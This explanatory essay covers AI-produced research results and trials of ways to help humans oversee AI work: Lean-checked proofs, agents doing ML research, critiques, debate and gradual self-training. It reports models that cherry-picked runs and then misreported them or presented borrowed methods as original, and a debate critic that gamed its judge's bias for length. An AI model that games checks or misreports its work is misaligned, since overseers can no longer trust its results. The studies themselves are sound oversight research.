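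Google DeepMind's agents proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026. In number systems somewhat larger than the whole numbers, factoring into primes can stop being unique, and the class group measures how badly it fails. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, for every odd prime ℓ, that a certain part of the class group has an average size of exactly 2 across one large family of these systems. Mathematicians had known this for ℓ = 3 since 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average is finite. The agents proved that it is 2, in a 191-page paper. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the mathematician Carlo Pagano collaborated with them, and the agents also wrote the Lean version of the main theorems without adding any assumptions.

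In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that in effect halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack. Confirming the weakness took far less effort than noticing it, and HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to dispute the finding, withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

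### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, earlier results and a few standard axioms. A reader can therefore know that a 191-page argument holds without understanding it.

A Lean proof file can look complete when it isn't. The author can put a placeholder where a step is missing, add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom, or let ordinary compiled code settle a step that the kernel should check. All of these leave visible traces in the file, so anyone can check for them. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* looked for these traces in ten proofs that OpenAI published and found none in the main files.

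The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture people care about. A mismatch causes no error message and, in noze's words, leaves "a theorem that is true and off target". For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody forgets to write "greater than 2", the formal statement is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could then disprove it in one line, and Lean would correctly accept the disproof, even though it has no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. To rule this out, a person has to read the statement and every definition it uses, which usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

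On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of them, or about 156. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. In the release notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026), OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues". People must referee the results that have no Lean version, as mathematicians did for First Proof, where they found errors in most of the proofs.

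A paper can also claim more than its Lean file covers. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof does not cover that claim, so readers have to rely on the written argument.

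Lean also does not show whether a theorem is worth knowing or why it is true. OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen describes an AI proof of a result he had left open in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct, partly because a Lean version reportedly existed, but expected to need time to digest it. So he had good reason to believe a theorem in his own field before he understood the argument.

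### Inventing a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether models could come up with a new idea in machine learning. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and asked for a new way to train an existing model further that would beat a strong known method. They compared the results with SDPO, a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method achieved 2 percent, which amounts to no improvement.

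The problem was new to the models but not to everyone, and a program could score each attempt. Finding out where the scores came from took much more work. Owen and Bye had to go through every result by hand, so the task still needed human checkers despite its automatic score. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs averages about 1.5 points above the mean, even if the method contributes nothing. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented methods that drew on existing work as original.

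They then tried two newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without crediting it, and Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up. Neither matched the original result, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The test covers only one invention, though, and the models might have done better or worse with a different paper.

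### Research questions that the authors had already answered

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions that no program can score. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

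The two papers received scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, repairing broken machines and compiling finished papers. Their opening ideas resembled those the human researchers had started with. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and wrote up the failures as findings. One agent tried several signals that might reveal a change in the data and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

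The agents also received AI reviews as they worked. In fifteen rounds, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that Kirgis and colleagues later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. These results don't show that an AI reviewer could serve as the missing check for research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

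Unlike Owen and Bye, they found no attempt to inflate results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the data contradicted them, possibly because the agents had no score to raise, though the two studies also used different models.

The evidence covers only two questions, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers, knew that an AI system had written the papers. The paper discloses that several members of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the grades were so low that a modest bias among the graders would not change the verdict. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures, which makes a fault in the original software a less likely explanation. The results don't show whether newer models would do better, and Opus 4.8 is no longer the strongest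 Claude model.

### Progress below the passing mark

A rejection also doesn't show how close the attempt came. In another 2026 trial, a researcher asked twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce one experiment from a 2018 paper. In the experiment, two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

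Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, so pass-or-fail scoring would have shown no progress for years and then a sudden leap, even though the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. Some later failures came from small mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the lying program cooperate with the honest one. The earliest attempts were so far from working that even a good scoring program could barely have distinguished between them, and the researcher concludes that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023. Some tasks may therefore seem uncheckable now only because the attempts are still poor.

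That is a fair warning against reading too much into two rejected papers. It is weaker as a forecast, because the experiment was not new to people and probably not new to the models either. The researcher could list 14 requirements because the 2018 paper had already shown what a right answer looks like. For an open question, somebody would have to decide what counts as partial progress without knowing the answer.

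### Choosing experiments well

The best result for AI on research judgement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight new machine-learning problems with no solution online and recruited 24 experts with related research experience. Human and AI contestants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each contestant had 40 hours on one graphics processor and 120 hours of elapsed time.

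Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing a contestant needed to reach a given score. If the best expert on a problem needs 20 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of an expert's cost per run. The leading models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

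This seems to contradict the two earlier studies, but the tests differ in several ways.

| Study | Feedback during the work | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen and Bye | Automatic score | A published invention | 15 and 2 percent of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI reviews | The bar for a leading conference | Two rejections |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Score after each experiment | Best expert with the same budget | 2.3 times as efficient |

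Feedback alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the models in the invention test also had a score and still did badly. The standard of comparison matters too, since an expert with 40 hours of computing is easier to beat than a paper that a team chose to publish because its idea worked. The models also differ, as Opus 5.5 is newer than any model that the other two studies tested on problems whose answers the model couldn't yet have read. Contestants didn't choose which problem was worth solving, and Jaffe and Sherburn say that their test covers only part of research taste and that they designed the problems to be easy to verify with quick feedback.

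Models do worse when they have to make that choice. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research and kept 92 pairs on which the researchers strongly agreed. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred proposal 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar gap in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. METR's staff likewise found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Agreement with researchers is an imperfect standard, but the results are similar across several fields.

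### Familiar steps in a new order

A problem can be new to everyone even if every step of its solution is familiar. The support of the training data is the set of inputs that have some chance of appearing in training. Reweighting needs overlap, which means that the tasks the model is used for must lie within this support. A whole research problem usually lies outside it, but the individual steps of a solution may lie within it. Suppose a mathematician knows 1,000 standard moves and a proof takes 20 of them. There are 10<sup>60</sup> possible sequences, and people have tried almost none. A model that has learned the moves can reach a new theorem by combining them, provided something stops it when a move is wrong.

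Yuen noted that the 2026 AI proof started where his own paper had left off, and then used further techniques to get past the point where his strategy failed. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes a mathematician named Wood, who recognised "very similar ideas in the literature" that OpenAI's model had not credited. In engineering, *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes another 2026 result, in which an AI system made one piece of scientific software more than 15 percent faster than the best human version. The experts who had set the problem said its strategy resembled that of the best people, "but executed better". The essay contrasts such gains with deeper contributions from people, such as Muon, a new training algorithm that cut the time for a standard training task by 21 percent.

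It is harder to say whether the auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof was a new idea or a recombination of known ones. Mathematicians often introduce auxiliary equations, but nobody had thought of this one, and there may be no sharp boundary between the two kinds of idea. How far a model can get by recombining known ideas depends on how early it learns that a step is bad. Lean rejects a false step in a proof at once. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study also worked in familiar steps, such as reading papers, running experiments and writing, and they carried out most of these competently. But no program rejected their decision to abandon a promising idea after a few hours, and the rest of the project depended on that decision.

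Lean's kernel can check a model's proof of a familiar statement even if the proof uses concepts new to people. If the statement itself uses a new concept, people have to understand that concept before they can interpret the result. Suppose a model invents a quantity, proves that it is zero for a certain AI system, and explains that a zero value rules out deception. Lean can check the proof, but a person has to judge whether the quantity has anything to do with deception. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written safety assessments to drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to people, and warn that some arguments for the safety of very powerful systems may be impossible for people to follow. None of the 2026 results in mathematics or cryptography tests the case where the statement uses a new concept, because people had already written down the conjectures and the codes.

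### Which successes get counted

People can count a research result as a success only after somebody has checked it, so the record of what AI systems have achieved on new problems is a selected sample, just as the training labels are. Suppose a model answers 1,000 open problems that Lean can check and 1,000 that nobody can judge, all with equal confidence. If 90 of the checkable answers are right, people will learn which 90. But the list of known successes would be the same whether none of the other 1,000 answers were right or 500 were. A long list of proved theorems is therefore good evidence about how well models prove theorems, but poor evidence for or against their skill at research strategy.

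Within mathematics, the number of attempts is often missing too. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9 percent. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the results as full solutions, so the rate for full solutions was about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues still call the result "insanely impressive". An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45 percent, and a reader who saw only the solved problems could not have told whether the rate was 45 percent or 9 percent.

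Peer review of AI-written papers has the same weakness. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can easily submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10 percent chance of getting past tired reviewers, a developer who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by fixing the questions before the agents started and reporting the failures. But they have only two results, because they could use only questions that a research team had spent months answering. Only that team could grade the work in such detail, and each grading took days.

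## Trials of AI assistance for human checkers

If the researchers who graded those two AI-written papers had ten thousand to judge, they would have the expertise but not the time. An assistant that pointed them to the weakest experiment in each paper might cut days of grading to hours, and let them check some papers that would otherwise take too long. Lean already does something similar for mathematics, since a reader can trust a long proof after reading only its statement and definitions.

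### Oversight as a quantity

Scalable oversight means judging an AI system's work by methods that still function when the system is very capable. Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, describes a system that takes too many actions for people to examine them all closely, though they could understand any one of them given enough time. Shlegeris considers this situation more central than the one often discussed, in which an action is too subtle for any person to understand. When time is the limit, the value of an assistant is how much it improves the verdicts for the same human effort.

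Suppose a company has 50,000 reviewer hours for 100,000 outputs, or half an hour for each. As in the earlier example of hard tasks, the reviewers accept half of the wrong outputs, and about 52 percent of the accepted work is right. If an assistant helped them accept only a quarter of the wrong outputs in the same half-hour, 68 percent of the accepted work would be right.

The company could also buy fewer, better labels. If very capable models learn from fewer examples than current ones, 500 verdicts that take 100 hours each might teach a model more than 100,000 verdicts that take half an hour each. Shlegeris thinks people often neglect this possibility, and suggests imagining researchers who can label a few cases themselves at great expense, rather than none. Reviewing the subtlest actions would use up the project's whole budget, so in practice they are the same as actions people can't check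 at all.

### Written critiques

In the simplest form of assistance, a model lists faults for the checker to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the early trials, in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries in 2022 and in model-written code in 2024, although the critics sometimes invented problems. The 2022 study also found that larger models write better critiques but produce outputs that are harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that the critiques keep pace with the outputs they are meant to check.

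More recently, *ExCritique* (2026) also reported a gain, from a visual tool for reviewing AI-written explanations in bulk. In a short, timed task, people who used it found more faulty explanations than people with a basic tool. Shlegeris considers the number of faults found in a fixed time to be the measure that matters.

In two larger trials, the help achieved little. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and asked each four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People could question GPT-3.5 about each one. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its direct answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions. People were right 55 percent of the time alone and 71 percent after talking to the model. On average, they would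 have done slightly better, at 75 percent, by accepting its direct answer every time.

When the model's direct answer was wrong, people reached the correct answer in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had changed its answer during the conversation. In most of the others, people noticed that the model contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that contradictions won't reveal a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

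Half of the people first read arguments the model had written for both answers. The arguments didn't significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. That comparison wasn't planned, so it needs to be repeated.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from Bowman and colleagues, whose participants had used a model's help to outperform both the model and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were right less often. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. That strategy beats the model only while people have knowledge that the model lacks, so its success is weak evidence about oversight of a more knowledgeable model.

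A critique can also pull reviewers towards one another. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four raters, this may be chance, but if a shared critique does pull ratings together, a panel of four provides little more than one independent opinion.

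### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. The hope is that the copy defending the right answer can expose the flaw in the wrong one. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

The early results depended on what the judge could see. Two trials in 2022 found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a story hidden from the judge, but the gains were small or absent when the judge could see everything. Part of debate's advantage may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than weighing it. Many experiments also favored debate by forcing the adviser in consultancy to defend the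 wrong answer half of the time. Elasky and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend.

Judges rarely come to a claim without prior beliefs, and two later studies examined judges who already held them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views judged claims about COVID-19, and debate beat a single adviser by 10 percent overall. The gain was 15.2 percent for people with mainstream views and 4.7 percent for sceptics. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments, such as mirror life, and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue over each pair. They had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic.

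Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser barely changed it (51.3 percent before and 48.8 after). The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6 percent is poor for a question with two options. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which would put the margin of error at about ten points, so the debates may have done little more than bring misled people back to the accuracy of guessing. Groups that used weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Carro and colleagues also tested whether a corrected belief carried over to a related question. Accuracy there rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which they describe as transfer, but the gain was not statistically significant in their own test.

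With AI models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent. When several copies of one model deliberated, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. This pattern reversed when the panel contained different models.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such mixed results. In their version, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. They also recorded how often a judge that reached the correct verdict had worked through the solution itself instead of summarising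 what the other models had written.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain over a single adviser (points) | Judge does its own checking, adviser only (percent) | Judge does its own checking, debate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99 | 98 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88 | 91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100 | 100 |
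| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82 | 31 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67 | 53 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Where debate worked, it helped mostly by reducing how often judges approved wrong solutions, a drop of 7 to 10 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds added almost nothing. These results come from only five pairs, and the gain for the first pair halved to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

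Weak judges sometimes do better when their advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), pairs of advisers worked through their disagreements step by step instead of attacking each other. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3 percent but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The pattern appeared with only one of the two pairs tested.

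### Training against a critic

A checker that works on finished outputs may fail once a model trains against it, as in the experiments where training for approval made judges less accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics at Google DeepMind, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic, which was the same model in another role, received 0.25. Neither the solver nor the judge saw the answer key during training.

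Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse and the judge's verdicts became less informative. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent without the critic and 74.7 percent with it, compared with 77.3 percent for training with the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap. The judge's longer reliability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

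The critic also learned to exploit the judge's bias towards long texts. In preliminary runs its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. A 150-word limit fixed this, but it sometimes left no room for a subtle point. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. They could measure whether the judge's verdicts were still accurate because they had an answer key, which nobody would have for uncheckable tasks.

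### Splitting a task into parts

A checker can also divide a hard question into easier ones. Christiano and colleagues proposed a form of this in 2018, called iterated amplification. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as combining the answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for the hard question. The model trained on that signal can then help with even harder questions.

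The second study by Recchia and colleagues tested a modest version of splitting. They paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 GPT-4 answers each, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. Half of the freelancers also received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4, to help them decide. For a sentence in Lojban, the list began with questions about the exact meanings of two words. Experts confirmed that for every wrong answer, at least one question on the list was likely to point a layperson in the right direction.

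The list didn't make people more accurate. Those who had it were right 73 percent of the time, and those without it 74 percent. In the first of two waves of participants, the list slightly lowered accuracy (72 against 74 percent). In the second, after the researchers changed the instructions and paid for correct answers, it made no clear difference. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 percent, so about 16 hours of research per person did not improve accuracy. In both groups, people also became more confident in the answers after their research, including the wrong ones. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for agents' work, which listed a task's requirements one by one, had also failed to make people more accurate, though it made them faster.

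These results are a reason to be wary of lists of questions written by the model whose work is under review. They don't show whether people would do better if they had to answer each small question and a fixed rule then combined the answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a protocol of that kind that accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes ten of them less than once in a thousand times, however persuasive the model is.

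### Which tasks gain from help

Help works best when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. A critic of a computer program can name an input on which it fails, and the judge only has to run the program on that input. In the logic problems of Elasky and colleagues, critics pointed to a grid square that the proposed rule got wrong. In both cases, the judge didn't need to trust the critic. A reviewer of an invoice fix can likewise test the claim "this fails on 29 February".

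AI assistance helps people less when they check work without flaws, because nobody can point to the absence of a fault. A missing paper in a literature review is an intermediate case, because the omission is easy to confirm once somebody names the paper, but the critic has to know the paper exists.

Splitting a checking task works when the parts can be checked separately. Suppose a software change touches 400 files and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each. If the files don't affect one another, the review takes 100 hours, which several people can share. If any two files might conflict, spending three minutes on each pair adds almost 4,000 hours. Splitting also increases false alarms. If reviewers wrongly object to 2 percent of sound parts, about a third of sound changes with 20 parts will draw at least one objection.

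Some arguments are hard to check even when split into steps, because each step looks fine and the mistake lies somewhere in a long chain. Theorists who study debate call these obfuscated arguments and have designed protocols that should make them less of a danger. Elasky and colleagues didn't test those protocols in their experiments. They used only tasks with answers that a program could verify, and they hypothesize that debate could be used on fuzzier work, such as finding a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal.

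### Small steps in place of one jump

If an assistant trained on short tasks helps people check slightly longer ones, those people's verdicts can train the next assistant. Repeating this extends the labels to longer tasks in small steps, so each new task is close in length to some that are already labelled. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a version of this without people. Their method, gradual self-training, uses a model to label the examples from the next stage, trains a new model on those labels, and repeats.

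One experiment used photographs of American high-school seniors, labelled male or female. A model trained on 2,000 labelled pictures from 1905 to 1935 was right on 98 percent of other pictures from those years but only 75 percent of pictures from 1969 to 1973. Training it on its own labels for the later pictures raised this to 77 percent. Training it on its own labels for 14,000 pictures from the years between, in chronological order, raised it to 84 percent. In a similar test on handwritten digits rotated by up to 60 degrees, the model reached 33 percent when it trained directly on the most rotated digits and 88 percent when the rotation increased gradually.

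The tasks themselves have to get harder in small steps. When the researchers replaced the partly rotated digits with a mixture of upright and fully rotated ones, and slowly raised the share of rotated ones, the result was no better than jumping straight to fully rotated digits. Similarly, a company that has only one-hour fixes needs to add tasks of two hours, four hours and so on, rather than a few 1,000-hour projects.

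Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit for one step of self-training with a linear classifier:

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρ*R*) × old loss + α\* + sampling error

The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is never smaller than the error rate. ρ is the furthest that any input moves in the step, and 1/*R* is the margin, the target distance between the examples and the model's dividing line. α\* is the loss of the best possible classifier after the step. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of unlabelled examples. The theorem requires ρ to be less than the margin, because otherwise an input could cross the dividing line in one step and get the wrong label.

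The factor in front of the old loss is at least 2, so the limit at least doubles with every step. Starting from a loss of 0.02, the ten-step version of the theorem gives a limit of at least 0.02 × 2<sup>11</sup>, or about 41, which is useless because the loss can't exceed 1. The actual loss can also grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence of shifts in which it doubles every two steps even with unlimited unlabelled data, and a loss of 0.02 becomes at least 0.32 after ten. Adapting in a single jump can still be worse. In another of their examples, a model that is perfect at the start gets everything wrong two steps later, and self-training on the final inputs alone doesn't help.

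Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a limit that adds errors instead of multiplying them. Write ε<sub>0</sub> for the starting error, *T* for the number of steps and Δ for the average distance between neighbouring stages. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, the error after *T* steps is at most

ε<sub>0</sub> + *T*Δ + *T*/√*n*

*T*Δ is the length of the whole path. Cutting the path into more steps makes each step shorter and leaves *T*Δ unchanged, but *T*/√*n* grows because every round of labelling adds sampling error. A moderate number of steps is therefore best, and in their experiments on four data sets the error first fell and then rose as they added steps. Long tasks make the last term larger because there are fewer examples of them. A company with thousands of one-hour tasks may have only a dozen that took six months.

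The case for small steps over one jump rests on the examples of Kumar and colleagues and on the experiments. The improved limit doesn't establish it by itself, because the paper's first lemma gives the starting model, without any further training, a limit of ε<sub>0</sub> plus a constant times the direct distance from start to finish, which is never longer than the path. In the proof of Wang and colleagues' formal version, the new model fits the old one's predictions as they stand, whereas Kumar and colleagues turn them into hard yes-or-no labels, and their worst case depends on this. People's verdicts are usually yes or no.

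### Ten rounds of doubling

If people can reliably check one-hour tasks and each round of assistance doubles that length, ten rounds would let them check tasks of 1,024 hours, about half a working year. How much they can trust the result depends on how errors grow. The table compares the error rates, in percent, under three assumptions about that growth.

| Round | Checkable length (hours) | Each round adds 2 points | 2 percent at the start, growing by a factor of 1.3 | 2 percent at the start, doubling |
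|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 7 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 16 | no limit |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 28 | no limit |

The first assumption resembles a result of Kumar and colleagues for self-training on inputs that don't shift, where a loss of 0.02 grows to at most 0.22 in ten rounds. The factor of 1.3 is only an illustration and is smaller than any factor their theorem for shifting inputs allows. The last column repeats that theorem's best case for a single step. The first two assumptions give similar results after ten rounds, but after twelve they give 24 and 47 percent.

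A company could not easily find out which column applied to it. To distinguish error rates of 2 and 2.6 percent with the usual statistical confidence, it would need true verdicts on roughly 10,000 tasks at each of the two lengths. By the time the growth in the error rate became obvious, the tasks would be so long that a single audit took weeks. At the ratio of review time to task time in GDPval, an expert would need about 276 hours to review one task of 1,024 hours.

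The example also assumes that help is equally useful in every round. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* estimates how likely a weaker system is to oversee a stronger one successfully, based on capability ratings like those of chess players. Elasky and colleagues report that, of the four games in that work, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ratings when each system oversaw the next, but all the rates fell as the overseen system became stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening in newer models, so checkable work can also become uncheckable.

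### Errors that help does not remove

Splitting a fuzzy question produces some clear parts and usually leaves a fuzzy one. A laboratory choosing a five-year research strategy can check the cost of each experiment, the size of the team and the claims about earlier work. It still has to decide how much each consideration should count, and checking the parts doesn't settle that. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same difficulty with assessments of whether an AI system is safe. The conclusion could be badly wrong even if every experiment is sound, because the people or agents combining the evidence may misjudge how much the experiments depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues don't think debate or related methods solve this well yet.

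The assistants' errors may also be correlated. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing a certain fault in a new payment database, and the company rejects the database if any of them objects. If their errors are independent, all five miss the fault about three times in 10,000. Now suppose they all use assistants built on the same model, and 5 percent of the time the model gives them a convincing reason to ignore the fault. The company will then approve the faulty database at least 5 percent of the time, more than 150 times as often. Adding a sixth reviewer with the same assistant would hardly change that. In a chain of ten assistants, each trained with the help of the one before it, a blind spot in the first can pass to all the others.

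Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before anyone relies on debate, whether the critic judges solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge really verifies what the critic writes. They recommend running these tests on the kind of task where the company plans to use debate. The tests require known correct answers, which the software company has for invoice fixes but not for database replacements.
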